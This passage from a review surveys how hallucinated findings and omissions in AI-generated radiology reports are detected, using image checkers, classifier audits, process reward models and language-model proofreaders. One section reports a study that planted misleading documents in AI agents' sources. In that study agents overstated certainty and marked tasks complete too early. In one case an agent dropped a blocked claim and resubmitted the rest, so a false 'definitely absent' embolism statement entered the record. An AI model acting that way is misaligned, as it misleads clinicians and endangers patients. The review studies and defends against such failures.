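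The 2024 paper also tested correction. Software removed the words for each rejected finding, and a language model, Llama 3.2, turned the remaining words into a proper sentence. Similarity to the reference reports rose by 36% to 45% for six generators, averaged over three metrics. But in one printed example, the draft ruled out four conditions, and the checker rejected "no pneumothorax". The corrected sentence rules out the other three conditions "or other significant abnormalities". If the checker was right, the patient has a pneumothorax, and the phrase "other significant abnormalities" still wrongly rules it out.

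### What a box proves

In grounded reporting, the model that writes the report also locates its findings on the image. MAIRA-2, for example, can attach a box to each finding it describes. The box shows the radiologist where to look and makes some errors easy to spot, such as a "left" effusion with a box over the right lung.

A box drawn by the report generator doesn't prove that the finding is there. The same network produces the sentence and the coordinates, so a generator that invents an effusion can also place a box at the base of the lung, where effusions usually collect. Similarly, Harrison.Rad 1.5 often gave wrong answers even though the image region that most influenced it was usually the right one. Statements of normal findings don't have a box at all, so a false "no pneumothorax" gives the reader no marked region to check.

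Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, tested how much a box reveals about CT and MRI images. They trained a small vision-language model to draw a box around any named structure or lesion. For each one mentioned in a text, it draws a second box for an alternative that should be somewhere else, such as the right kidney instead of the left. The uncertainty score is

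*U* = 1 − (*s*⁺ − IoU × *s*⁻)

where *s*⁺ is the confidence in the box for the stated item, *s*⁻ is the confidence in the box for the alternative, and IoU is the overlap between the two boxes. In a published example, a text described a normal right kidney. The confidence was 0.536 for the kidney and 0.954 for the alternative, "thoracic cavity". The score was 0.815, which implies an overlap of about 0.37, and the checker correctly flagged the kidney.

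One way to measure confidence is to draw several boxes for the same item and see how well they agree. Used alone, this had an AUROC of 0.36, worse than guessing, because boxes for invented items tended to agree more than boxes for real ones. This may be because the model places boxes in the usual position when there is nothing to find. Comparing the result with the alternative raised the AUROC to 0.88. The probabilities of the box coordinates had an AUROC of 0.84 even without this comparison.

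### CT, MRI and pathology

Song and colleagues also compared their checker with GPT-5.1, a general vision-language model, prompted to find the hallucinations. The test used 1,904 images paired with texts written by four models, and about half of the texts contained a hallucination. The ranges span the results for the four models.

| | CT recall | CT precision | MRI recall | MRI precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
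| Box checker | 60–63% | 60–68% | 92–97% | 90–94% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57–71% | 53–65% | 66–80% | 59–75% |

Random flags would have a precision of about 50%, so neither method did well on CT. The MRI results are impressive, but the researchers induced the hallucinations by using labels other than the true one, such as a different organ. Because the checker chooses its alternatives in much the same way, it probably catches these errors more easily than a generator's spontaneous mistakes. *CorBenchX* (2025) is a large chest X-ray benchmark for general vision-language models, but its errors are also inserted.

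*EviGround-CT* (Li, Ni and Li, 2026) uses whole chest CT scans. Its checker takes a full sentence from the draft report, such as one about a nodule in the right upper lobe, and marks the matching region in three dimensions. It supported 50 of 137 findings in AI-written reports (36.5%). When given only the type of finding, it supported 26.3%, so the location and description in the sentence help.

This method can't yet flag errors in a new patient's draft, because a finding counts as supported only if the checker's region matches one that annotators have already marked. Not all of the 87 unsupported findings are hallucinations, because the annotations are incomplete and the checker makes errors. Even when a sentence described a finding that annotators had marked, the checker located it closely enough only 72% of the time. Sharing one image encoder between the generator and checker lowered the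 share of supported findings from 36.5% to 29.9%. The checker's regions also became less accurate, so the drop doesn't show that the two models had begun to make the same mistakes.

No separate image checker for pathology reports seems to exist yet. The closest work builds the check into the generator. *QCAgent* (2026) retrieves evidence from the slide and uses it to revise its report. *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (2026) estimates confidence in a report using a text-similarity model and retrieved text.

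### Image classifiers as auditors

An image classifier gives a probability for each abnormality on a fixed list. Image classifiers are older and simpler than report generators, and because they write no text, they can't produce stock phrases. *CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) used one to audit and correct draft chest X-ray reports in four steps.

1. RadGraph and a language model break the draft into simple claims, such as "a pleural effusion exists".
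2. A classifier marks each of the 14 CheXpert labels as present or absent in the image.
3. A second language model writes a short program that looks up each claim in the classifier's results.
4. Another language model rewrites the draft where the claims and the results disagree.

The process took about nine seconds and cost less than one cent per report. The table shows the effect on 4,145 drafts by MedGemma-4B. The figures for the 13 labels other than "No Finding" are calculated from the published results.

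| | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 labels | 19.2% | 46.8% | 28.5% | 52.4% |
| "No Finding" | 81.6% | 86.0% | 14.5% | 67.2% |
| The other 13 labels | about 15% | about 22% | about 46% | about 34% |
| Pneumothorax | 8.5% | 34.9% | 31.7% | 14.9% |
| Pleural effusion | 17.6% | 37.6% | 44.1% | 22.3% |

Most of the overall gain comes from "No Finding", the label for a normal X-ray, which makes up more than half of the positive labels. For abnormalities and devices, precision rose but recall fell. MedGemma had reported a pneumothorax in roughly 376 drafts and was right in 32 of them. Correction removed about 316 of the false reports, but also 17 of the 32 true ones. The same happened with MAIRA-2, whose recall for pneumothorax fell from 24.8% to 9.9%. Flagging suspect sentences instead of correcting them automatically would give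 a radiologist the chance to keep the true findings.

The classifier also learned from CheXbert labels of radiologists' reports, and the test used the same kind of labels. The correction therefore moves drafts toward what radiologists in this dataset tend to include and omit. The classifier can check only claims covered by its fixed list of labels. One draft mentioned a right-sided chest tube, but the list has no labels for chest tubes or sides, so those claims went unchecked.

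*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) also uses a classifier but does not change the report. A small language model receives the report and the classifier's scores for nine abnormalities, and flags any mismatch for a clinician to review, including high scores for findings missing from the report. When the two don't match, either the report or the classifier may be wrong.

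### Learning from a generator's own mistakes

Thomas and colleagues developed a checker that judges each sentence of a draft in light of the earlier sentences, without receiving the image. It is a process reward model, a type of model first developed to judge the steps of mathematical solutions in the same way.

The model's input starts with the indication, the imaging technique and any comparison with earlier scans. The draft report follows one sentence at a time, and after each one the model outputs the probability that the sentence is correct. Each earlier sentence is followed by its true label during training and by the model's own prediction in use. Earlier sentences can reveal a contradiction, such as "the lungs are clear" followed by a description of an opacity.

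The checker was trained on about 203,000 sentences that MAIRA-2 wrote for MIMIC-CXR images, roughly half of them wrong. RadNLI, the entailment model, labelled a sentence correct if any sentence in the reference report supported it. The checker therefore learned from real mistakes, but also from RadNLI's errors and from true findings labelled wrong because the radiologist had left them out.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC on MAIRA-2 | AUROC on CheXagent-8B |
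|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Word probabilities | 0.701 | – |
| ReXTrust | Hidden states | 0.819 | 0.411 |
| Process reward model, 0.5 billion parameters | Text | 0.834 | 0.729 |
| Process reward model, 3 billion parameters | Text | 0.841 | 0.754 |

The process reward model has only a small lead over ReXTrust on MAIRA-2's drafts, and the confidence intervals overlap. Its lead is much clearer on CheXagent-8B's drafts. Neither detector had trained on CheXagent-8B's drafts, but the process reward model needs only the text, which looks much the same whichever model wrote it.

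A text-only model can do this well because some kinds of sentence are wrong more often than others. In one published example, the model gave "no effusion" a probability of 0.94 and mild degenerative changes of the spine only 0.09. Removing the indication or the technique lowered the larger model's AUROC by less than 0.02, so most of the information must come from the draft. But if two patients have identical drafts and clinical details, the model gives both the same scores, even if only one of them has the disease. Thomas and colleagues suggest adding the image in future work.

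The scores did help identify bad reports. Rejecting the 10% of MAIRA-2 drafts with the lowest average score raised the CheXbert F1 of the rest from 0.329 to 0.344, and rejecting 20% raised it to 0.358. RadGraph F1 rose only from 0.222 to 0.225 when 20% were rejected. Rejection by ReXTrust's average score had slightly lowered CheXbert F1.

MAIRA-2 wrote 128 drafts for each examination. Picking the draft with the highest average checker score gave a CheXbert F1 of 0.308, lower than the 0.329 of its ordinary drafts, probably because drafts full of routine normal statements get high scores. A weighted method raised the F1 to 0.357. It groups drafts that have the same CheXbert labels, adds up the scores in each group and takes the best draft from the group with the highest total. This favors large groups, so part of the gain may come from a majority vote among the drafts and not from the checker.

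### Synthetic and natural errors

Researchers can create almost unlimited training data by altering reports, and they know which sentence they changed. But a checker that catches these errors may not catch the ones a report generator makes. Wang and Li found that models mostly invent common findings, whereas a random substitution may insert a rare one, such as a lung cyst, which a checker could learn to reject just because it is rare.

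Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem. In an early version of their test, with errors inserted into the text, a model that received only the report scored well. They replaced that test with groups of four pairs. Each group contains a report that says "no atelectasis" and another that says atelectasis is present, each paired with a high and a low classifier score for atelectasis from other patients. Every report and every score appears once in a matching pair and once in a conflicting one, so a model that uses only the report or only the score gets exactly half right. Their checker classified 98.5% of these pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules. This shows that the checker compares the report with the score, but radiologists wrote the reports and software produced the labels, so it doesn't show how many real errors the checker would find.

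The three papers from Rensselaer and IBM report no comparable test without the image, so some of their models' accuracy on fakes may come from the wording alone.

*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers that compare a statement with the radiologist's report and a cited reference text, not with the image. At a threshold that accepts 90% of supported statements, the checkers wrongly accepted between 5.8% and 14.5% of contradicted statements that the researchers had constructed, and an average of 23.9% of those written by AI. This suggests that checkers are less accurate on AI-written statements, although the comparison is indirect, partly because the AI-written set includes some deliberately inserted errors.

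The image-based studies also report weaker results on errors made by the report generators themselves than on inserted errors. The 2023 checker correctly classified 84% of the sentences in a test that mixed real and altered ones, but when it deleted sentences from machine-written reports, more of the reports moved away from the reference than toward it. The image-based detector by Zhou and colleagues did only modestly better than guessing on unaltered drafts. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since inserted errors are already labeled but identifying natural ones takes a reference report or a radiologist.

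Training on natural errors doesn't fully solve the problem either. The process reward model was trained on MAIRA-2's mistakes, and its AUROC fell by about 0.1 on CheXagent-8B. None of these studies directly compares the two kinds of training data. That would require training two identical networks, one on altered sentences and the other on a generator's labelled mistakes, and testing both on drafts by a third model that neither had seen.

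## Language models that proofread the text without the image

Some errors are visible without the image. If the findings section describes a left pleural effusion and the impression describes a right one, at least one of them is wrong. A proofreading model checks the finished report, sometimes along with the patient's details, and points out statements that conflict. Thomas and colleagues' process reward model also works from text alone, but it learned which kinds of sentence a report generator tends to get wrong. Most proofreading models are general language models with a prompt, and almost all the studies test them on reports that radiologists wrote.

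### What the text can reveal

The table shows typical errors and the information that gives them away.

| Error | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| "Clear fracture line" in the findings, "no definite fracture" in the impression | The sections contradict each other |
| A liver lesion of 1.2 cm in the findings, 1.2 mm in the impression | The measurements differ by a factor of ten |
| A normal prostate in a woman's report | The patient's recorded sex |
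| An urgent CT recommended after a normal chest X-ray | The recommendation doesn't fit the findings |
| A "small left pleural effusion" in both sections that is not in the image | Nothing in the text |

The last row shows the typical hallucinated finding. Nothing in the text would lead a proofreading model to flag it, because small effusions are common and the report is consistent.

Even when the text reveals a conflict, it may not show which statement is correct. If an effusion is on the right but the findings section says it is on the left, software that changes the impression to match the findings makes both sections wrong. In these studies, "omission" has the narrower meaning of a finding that appears in one section but not the other. A finding missing from the whole report creates no such mismatch to detect.

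### Tests with inserted errors

In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) took 256 CT, MRI and X-ray reports by radiologists and made four faulty versions of each, with one inserted error per version. They gave the models a plain prompt without examples (a zero-shot test). GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. The table combines their results for the three kinds of imaging.

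| Inserted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion moved from the right frontal lobe to the left | 68% | 52% |
| Physical impossibility | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | A stable cancer described as progressing | 79% | 67% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | An urgent CT after a normal chest X-ray | 78% | 66% |

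Neither a radiologist nor a report generator is likely to write "metal calcifications", so the lowest scores may matter less than the missed location errors. GPT-4.1 detected only 49% of location errors in MRI reports. Every report in the study contained an error, so there is no false-alarm rate, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, on 100 Chinese emergency reports with 64 inserted errors. The model found 60.9% of the errors in the first test and 84.4% in the second, after the researchers added six sample reports to the prompt. In the second test, two residents found 52% and 53%, and two senior radiologists found 84% and 94%. Nine of the model's 15 extra detections were findings missing from the impression.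 It caught 3 of these 12 omissions without the examples and all 12 with them, probably because the examples showed it what the researchers counted as an omission. It caught 17 of 18 wrong-side errors without the examples and 16 with them.

Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, tested whether language models could detect when a report's conclusion didn't match its findings. They took 3,000 cancer reports from Oxford hospitals and made 8,500 faulty versions by changing only the conclusion, for example by swapping left and right, changing "mildly" to "markedly", or inserting another patient's conclusion. The best general model, Llama 3.3, detected 84.6% of the faulty reports and flagged 14.2% of the originals. A model with 15 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of Llama 3.3, detected 94.7% and flagged 5.8% after training on the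 hospitals' own reports. The smaller model had an advantage because its training included the same kinds of inserted error as the test. When the researchers left certain pairs of severity words out of the training errors, its recall for errors involving those words fell by 1.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

Warr and colleagues also asked the general models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The models never gave a rating below 3, and more than 99% of the ratings were 4 or 5. With the same prompt, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and correct reports) was only 77% to 82%. Accuracy tended to rise with stated confidence, but because nearly every report got a 4 or 5, the ratings are little help in choosing which reports to check.

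### Tests on radiologists' own errors

Shen and colleagues then ran DeepSeek-R1, with the six examples, on 800 emergency reports that had not yet been reviewed. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of them, a flag precision (positive predictive value) of 56.5%. Omissions were the most common error (56 cases) and wrong sides the least common (6). Most of the serious false alarms were suggestions to add unimportant observations to the impression. Shen and colleagues don't give a recall for this run because the radiologists judged only what the model had flagged.

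Precision also depends on how many reviewers must confirm an error. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a test in New York on 55,339 chest X-ray reports. GPT-4 and a specially trained Llama 3 flagged the same 606 reports, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163, so precision was 49.5% if both had to confirm the error and 81.5% if one was enough.

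The largest study had by far the best results. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Two senior radiologists read the text of every report and found errors in 4.6%. Qwen3, an open model that did better than GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a first round, had a recall of 99% and a precision of 90%. It was nearly perfect on wrong units and numbering, but its precision was 83% for omissions and 75% for contradictions between findings and impression. On 44,839 reports from a second hospital, its balanced accuracy was 94%.

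These results are surprisingly good. Qwen3 matched the radiologists' final labels (F1 0.94) better than the two radiologists had matched each other before discussing their disagreements (F1 0.79). This is possible, since discussion can remove careless slips from the labels and the radiologists hadn't seen the model's output. But Qwen3's accuracy was only 96% in the first round, on 10,000 of the same reports, compared with 99% on the full set. Another group should repeat the test before hospitals rely on such figures.

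### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that their headline figures are hard to compare.

| Test | Errors | Share of reports with an error | Recall | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | Inserted | 100% | 67% | Not measurable |
| Llama 3.3, PET/CT | Inserted | 74% | 85% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1, six examples | Inserted | 50% | 84% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 800 reports | Natural | At least 15% | Unknown | 57% |
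| Qwen3, Kunming | Natural | 4.6% | 99% | 90% |

The type of error accounts for part of the difference. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026), a review, the older GPT-4 caught 82.7% of inserted errors in an earlier study, more than GPT-4.1 caught in the zero-shot test. The errors in the earlier study were mostly slips, such as misspellings or naming the wrong side of the body, while Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues chose errors that take more medical knowledge to recognise.

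The prompt can affect results as much as the model does. When Warr and colleagues swapped the order of the two possible answers, "consistent" and "inconsistent", the share of correct reports that Gemma 3 flagged rose from 16% to 71%. Including five examples in the prompt reduced this share to 3%, but recall fell to 59%. A hospital that uses a published method with a slightly different prompt may therefore get very different results.

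Precision also depends on how common errors are, for proofreading models as for any other detector. If a share *e* of reports contain an error, and the model flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of correct reports, then

flag precision = *r* × *e* / (*r* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*))

Applying this formula to the two PET/CT models, with their recall and false-alarm rates unchanged, gives the following:

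| Share of reports with an error | Small trained model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 74% (the PET/CT test) | 98% | 94% |
| 15% | 74% | 51% |
| 4.6% (Kunming) | 44% | 22% |
| 1% | 14% | 6% |

At 4.6%, more than half of the small model's flags are false alarms.

*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) reports low precision on real data. With a single prompt, a model flagged 192 of 1,000 hospital reports, and only 6.3% of the flags were right. The researchers then added a step that extracts the relevant parts of the report and another that checks whether each flag is a false alarm. These steps cut the number of flagged reports to 88 and raised precision to 15.9%, while the number of errors found stayed between 12 and 14.

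The rarity of errors is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek-R1 raised false alarms on 5% of the reports in the test with inserted errors but on 11% of the 800 routine reports. The researchers had carefully proofread the first set, whereas routine reports contain many harmless irregularities that a model may flag. In the Kunming study, a precision of 90% implies false alarms on only about 0.5% of correct reports, which distinguishes it from the other studies more than its recall does.

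### From human reports to AI drafts

Radiologists dictate, type and edit under time pressure, and their slips often affect only one part of a report. However, a report generator that wrongly writes "left pleural effusion" in the findings is likely to repeat the error in the impression. Many generators write only the findings, so there is no impression to compare them with.

If anything, a proofreader should be able to detect a smaller share of the errors in AI drafts. In the Mayo Clinic study, 4.6% of MAIRA-X's drafts had a critical error. If one in five of those errors contradicted something else in the draft, about 1% of drafts would have a critical error that a proofreader could detect, as in the bottom row of the precision table.

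Some checks should still work on AI-generated drafts. Software can compare a draft with the patient's sex, the body part examined and the list of earlier scans, which would catch a prostate reported in a woman or a comparison with a scan that doesn't exist. Proofreading may also be more useful after a radiologist has edited the draft. If the radiologist corrects the side of an effusion in the findings but forgets to correct it in the impression, the report contains the kind of conflict these models detect best. None of the studies here tested proofreading after editing.

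### Rules and language models

Older proofreading software uses fixed rules, such as flagging a report if the findings mention only the left side and the conclusion mentions the right. Rules take little computing power and are predictable, but they handle varied wording poorly. In the PET/CT test, keyword rules detected 45% of the faulty reports, while the largest trained model detected 97% and raised fewer false alarms. Keyword rules also did worse than a language model in the test by Cheng and colleagues.

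*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a similar gap for wrong-side errors. A commercial text-analysis tool was right about only 36% of the 898 reports it had flagged. A generative model judged the same reports with 97.4% accuracy from text alone and 98.3% when it could also query the image. The comparison favours the newer model because the test set contained only reports that the older tool had flagged.

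*RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model that spots unlikely words with rules about which terms belong together. The model can correct "left lung business" to "left upper lobe", for example, because the Chinese words for "business" and "upper lobe" sound alike. After a hospital in Wuhan introduced the system, the share of reports with such errors fell from 4.19% to 0.85%. Almost all of these errors were spelling mistakes, which AI drafts rarely contain. Wrong-side errors fell from 0.06% to 0.02%.

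In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of check on AI-written text. Six AI agents (language models that can search records and make entries) worked on 48 invented cases without seeing any images. Their three tasks were to summarise a finding and who had been told about it, prepare the radiology section for a tumor board (a meeting that plans cancer treatment), and update the status of a recommended follow-up. For 43 of the cases, the agents also worked on a second version in which one outside document contained a misleading statement. In one example, a letter placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

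The researchers looked for eight types of error:

- a wrong patient, examination, side or lesion
- more certainty than the source supports, or a false negation
- a wrong report status, such as "final" for a preliminary report
- outdated information presented as current
- disclosure to someone without access
- an event that nobody documented
- a missing finding or open question
- a task marked complete too early

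Eleven rules checked each entry's formal properties, including whether the cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. The language model Gemma 4 then checked whether the sources supported the entry's certainty, negation and timing, and looked for contradictions and omissions.

| Checks | Attempts with a high-severity error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
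| Basic permissions only | 19.4% | – |
| With rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| With rules and language model | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

High severity meant a possible immediate consequence for the patient's care. The reduction from rules alone was small enough to be due to chance, but the reduction from both together was not. About two-thirds of the blocks stopped a correct entry. This didn't measurably reduce the agents' success, because they could revise and resubmit, but a radiologist would have to deal with each false alarm.

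In one example, a rule stopped an agent from listing an effusion from the previous day's X-ray in the summary of a CT scan, because the cited report belonged to another examination. In another, the language model stopped an entry that called a patient's workup complete when the latest report recommended a biopsy. In a third, an agent wrote that a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) was "definitely absent", based on an outside scan from two days earlier, and called the report final. A rule blocked the claim that the report was final. The agent removed that claim and resubmitted the rest, and the false statement about the embolism went into the record.

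With both checks in place, 17.4% of the attempts with misleading information still ended in a high-severity error. Replacing Gemma 4 with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not clearly improve results in a test with two of the agents. Across all the tests with misleading information, 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited the misleading document as their source, so they looked well supported. A hallucinated finding in a draft report is even harder to catch from text, because it can only be checked against the image.

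## Detecting findings the draft leaves out

Sentence scores can't reveal omissions, so a draft with little in it can look safe. Suppose an X-ray shows a small pneumothorax and a broken rib, and the whole draft is "Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion." Both sentences are true, so the draft would look safer than a thorough one with a single doubtful sentence. The software needs another source to find what is missing, such as other drafts, the image itself or the doctor's reason for ordering the examination.

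*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) gives examples from an emergency department. In one, the X-ray showed fluid around both lungs, but the drafts by Lingshu and MedVersa left it out, and so did the radiologist's report.

Some omissions are harmless. Bannur and colleagues list phrases missing from AI drafts, with a rating of each one's clinical importance. Leaving out two rib fractures had significant implications, while leaving out a nipple shadow had none. Radiologists also disagree about what belongs in a report. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), two radiologists saw nothing to change in a report of a moderate pneumothorax, but a third marked a critical omission because a slightly flattened heart border might mean that trapped air was pressing on the heart.

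### Omissions in the training data

Radiologists' reports also leave out real findings, sometimes because the findings are irrelevant to the doctor's question. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compares reports from the public CheXpert collection with radiologists' annotations of the same images. The reports omitted 16 of 142 pleural effusions (11%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (38%) and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%).

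The last two rates come from few cases, but a generator trained on reports with omissions on that scale learns to leave out the same findings, possibly in every draft it writes. Published omission rates are also probably too low, because the usual comparison counts no error when a draft and its reference report omit the same finding.

Kobayashi and colleagues try to prevent the first problem during training. They edit a generator's draft into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that doesn't. Ordinary training would favor the version without the finding whenever the radiologist's report doesn't mention it. Their method instead treats the finding's presence as unknown and corrects the training with an estimate of how common the finding really is. This raised detection rates in their tests. The correction assumes that radiologists omit findings of a given type, such as small left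 effusions, at random, but they probably omit the faintest ones most often.

### Findings that appear only in other drafts

The sampling methods described earlier look for statements that other drafts fail to support. The same drafts can also reveal omissions:

1. The generator writes the draft under review and, for example, ten more drafts of the same image.
2. Software extracts the findings from every draft, with their side and location.
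3. It counts how many of the ten extra drafts mention each finding.
4. It removes the findings that the draft under review already contains.
5. It shows the radiologist any remaining finding whose count reaches a threshold.

If three of the ten extra drafts report a pneumothorax and the draft under review does not, a majority rule would miss the finding. RadFlag's threshold for MedVersa would also be too high to help, even if the draft stated "no pneumothorax". A list of possible omissions needs a lower threshold because overlooking a pneumothorax can do far more harm than checking the image again.

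The table shows how the threshold affects what reaches the radiologist, assuming that each draft mentions the finding independently with a fixed probability.

| Chance that one draft mentions it | At least 1 of 10 drafts | At least 3 of 10 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how often the extra drafts mention a pneumothorax that isn't there. For example, the original drafts for 1,000 patients might not report a pneumothorax, although 10 of the patients have one. If at least three extra drafts mention it for 5 of those 10 patients and for 20 of the other 990, the radiologist gets 25 alerts, of which 5 (20%) are correct. That could be acceptable because each alert concerns one specific finding. Showing where the extra drafts place the pneumothorax also helps. If three drafts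 all place it at the top of the right lung, the radiologist knows where to look, but if two place it on the right and one on the left, they may be guesses.

This method can't recover a finding that the generator never mentions. It also seems untested as an aid to radiologists. Zhao and colleagues came closest by using such counts to decide which findings to include in a report.

### Comparing the image with the finished report

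An image classifier can find abnormalities that the draft report omits. A second program extracts the findings from the report, and the software lists the abnormalities that only the classifier found. A radiologist then decides whether each one is real and worth reporting.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial system of this kind on radiologists' finished reports from two Dutch hospitals. The system could flag only seven kinds of finding, including nodules, consolidation, pneumothorax, rib fractures and misplaced devices.

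| Stage | X-rays |
|---|---|
| The software compares the image with the report | 25,104 |
| It finds a possible omission | 5,289 |
| A radiologist employed by the vendor selects clinically relevant omissions | 47 |
| The hospitals' own radiologists confirm them | 35 |

The vendor's radiologist spent about three seconds on each flagged case, less than five hours in total, and could dismiss most flags immediately. Some flags came from errors in the image analysis. Others came from vague reports, in which a phrase such as "known extensive disease" covered abnormalities that the text program searched for by name. The hospitals' radiologists rejected 12 of the 47 selected cases because seven findings were not clearly present, three were old and unchanged, and two were not clinically relevant.

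The 35 confirmed omissions were 25 nodules, 6 small pneumothoraces and 4 consolidations. One nodule, on an X-ray that the radiologist had reported as normal, turned out to be a metastasis of ovarian cancer. But only one flag in about 150 led to a confirmed omission. The study does not report recall, because nobody reviewed the X-rays that the software had not flagged. It also excluded bedside X-rays, which often show tubes and lines.

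Other studies with the same basic design had much higher precision. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues, 2023) checked chest X-rays and CTs at one English hospital trust. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* (Brin, Gilat and colleagues, 2025) used software that looked only for blood clots in the lungs, on CTs ordered to examine the heart.

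| Scans | Number | Flags or disagreements | Confirmed omissions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Netherlands | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 0.7% |
| Chest X-rays and CTs, England | 13,006 | 330 | 63 | 19% |
| Heart CTs, Israel | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 59% |

The English system used strict settings and produced few false alarms, but at those settings its image programs detect only 50% to 65% of abnormalities. This kind of check also depends on reading the report correctly. Of the system's 109 flags for lung nodules, 65 arose because the text program didn't recognize the radiologist's wording, such as "lesion" for a nodule. In the Israeli study, two of the 12 clots that seemed to be missing from the reports were actually mentioned. Newer language models may handle such wording better.

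In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, three programs checked 3,902 examinations for bleeding in the brain. Together they flagged 24 bleeds that the first reader had missed. A second reader found 16 of those and missed the other 8.

The largest comparison gives the least clear answer. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a trial at five English hospital trusts. The AI and the final report disagreed on 28,261 of 93,326 X-rays (30%). Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended action in 4,994, or 19%. (The abstract gives 6,750, a figure that also includes the 1,756 disagreements nobody reviewed.)

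Not all of these 4,994 cases are omissions. The reporters had access to the AI's results, and a report could disagree with the AI on one finding while describing another that needed the same follow-up. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite reporting errors but have not finished counting them. For 53 of the 558 cancers in the trial, the report was normal but the AI result was abnormal. The median time to diagnosis for those cancers was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both were abnormal, but the trial doesn't establish how many of the 53 were visible on the X-ray.

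Two other systems have been tested only on simulated omissions. In *Beyond the First Read*, Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) compared boxes drawn on the image instead of words. They deleted one of the radiologists' boxes from about 30% of abnormal chest X-rays, and their software flagged any detected abnormality that didn't overlap a remaining box. Recall was 78% and precision was 44%. The overlap rule prevents the software from flagging a nodule inside an area the radiologist has already marked for another reason.

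The second system, CoRaX, also tracks where the radiologist looks. It corrected about 21% of randomly simulated misses and 35% of those designed to be harder, according to RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography*. A report generator has no gaze to track, so CoRaX could help only while a radiologist reviews the draft.

Image comparison should be more precise on AI drafts than on the Dutch reports, because AI drafts omit findings more often. In the Mayo Clinic study, 12.7% of MAIRA-X's drafts had at least one omission. If software flagged half of those drafts and wrongly flagged 21% of the rest, 1,000 drafts would produce about 64 correct flags and 183 false ones, a precision of 26%. This estimate is rough because many of the omissions may involve findings that a classifier does not cover.

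### Checking summaries and notes against a text

Research on medical summaries and clinical notes has gone further, but the source there is text that already states the facts. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) flags unsupported sentences in a summary and shows the reader source sentences that the summary seems to omit. For each source sentence, a language model judges five times how important the sentence is and whether the summary covers it. The software averages these judgments and shows the sentence if both its importance and its lack of coverage reach a threshold.

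For example, suppose a sentence in the findings section describes a small pneumothorax that the impression omits. Four answers of "essential" (worth 1) and one of "relevant" (worth 0.5) give an importance of 0.9. Five answers of "omitted" give the maximum score of 1 for lack of coverage, so the sentence would pass most thresholds. The impression might also omit "Old healed rib fracture," but that sentence might score too low on importance to pass.

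One of the five test sets consisted of impressions that a language model had written from MIMIC-CXR findings sections. CARE showed the reader about 2 of the 8 source sentences per report and caught 90% of the omissions. The published error rates imply that roughly a third of the displayed sentences were real omissions. CARE also flagged 24% of the impression sentences and caught 83% of the unsupported ones. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so these figures mainly measure agreement between language models. On three sets of longer documents, CARE had to display 62% to 72% of the source for the reader to check.

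In a small study with 75 clinician reviews, coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with CARE. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, so the 79.0% appears to include omissions that the software displayed but the clinicians didn't act on.

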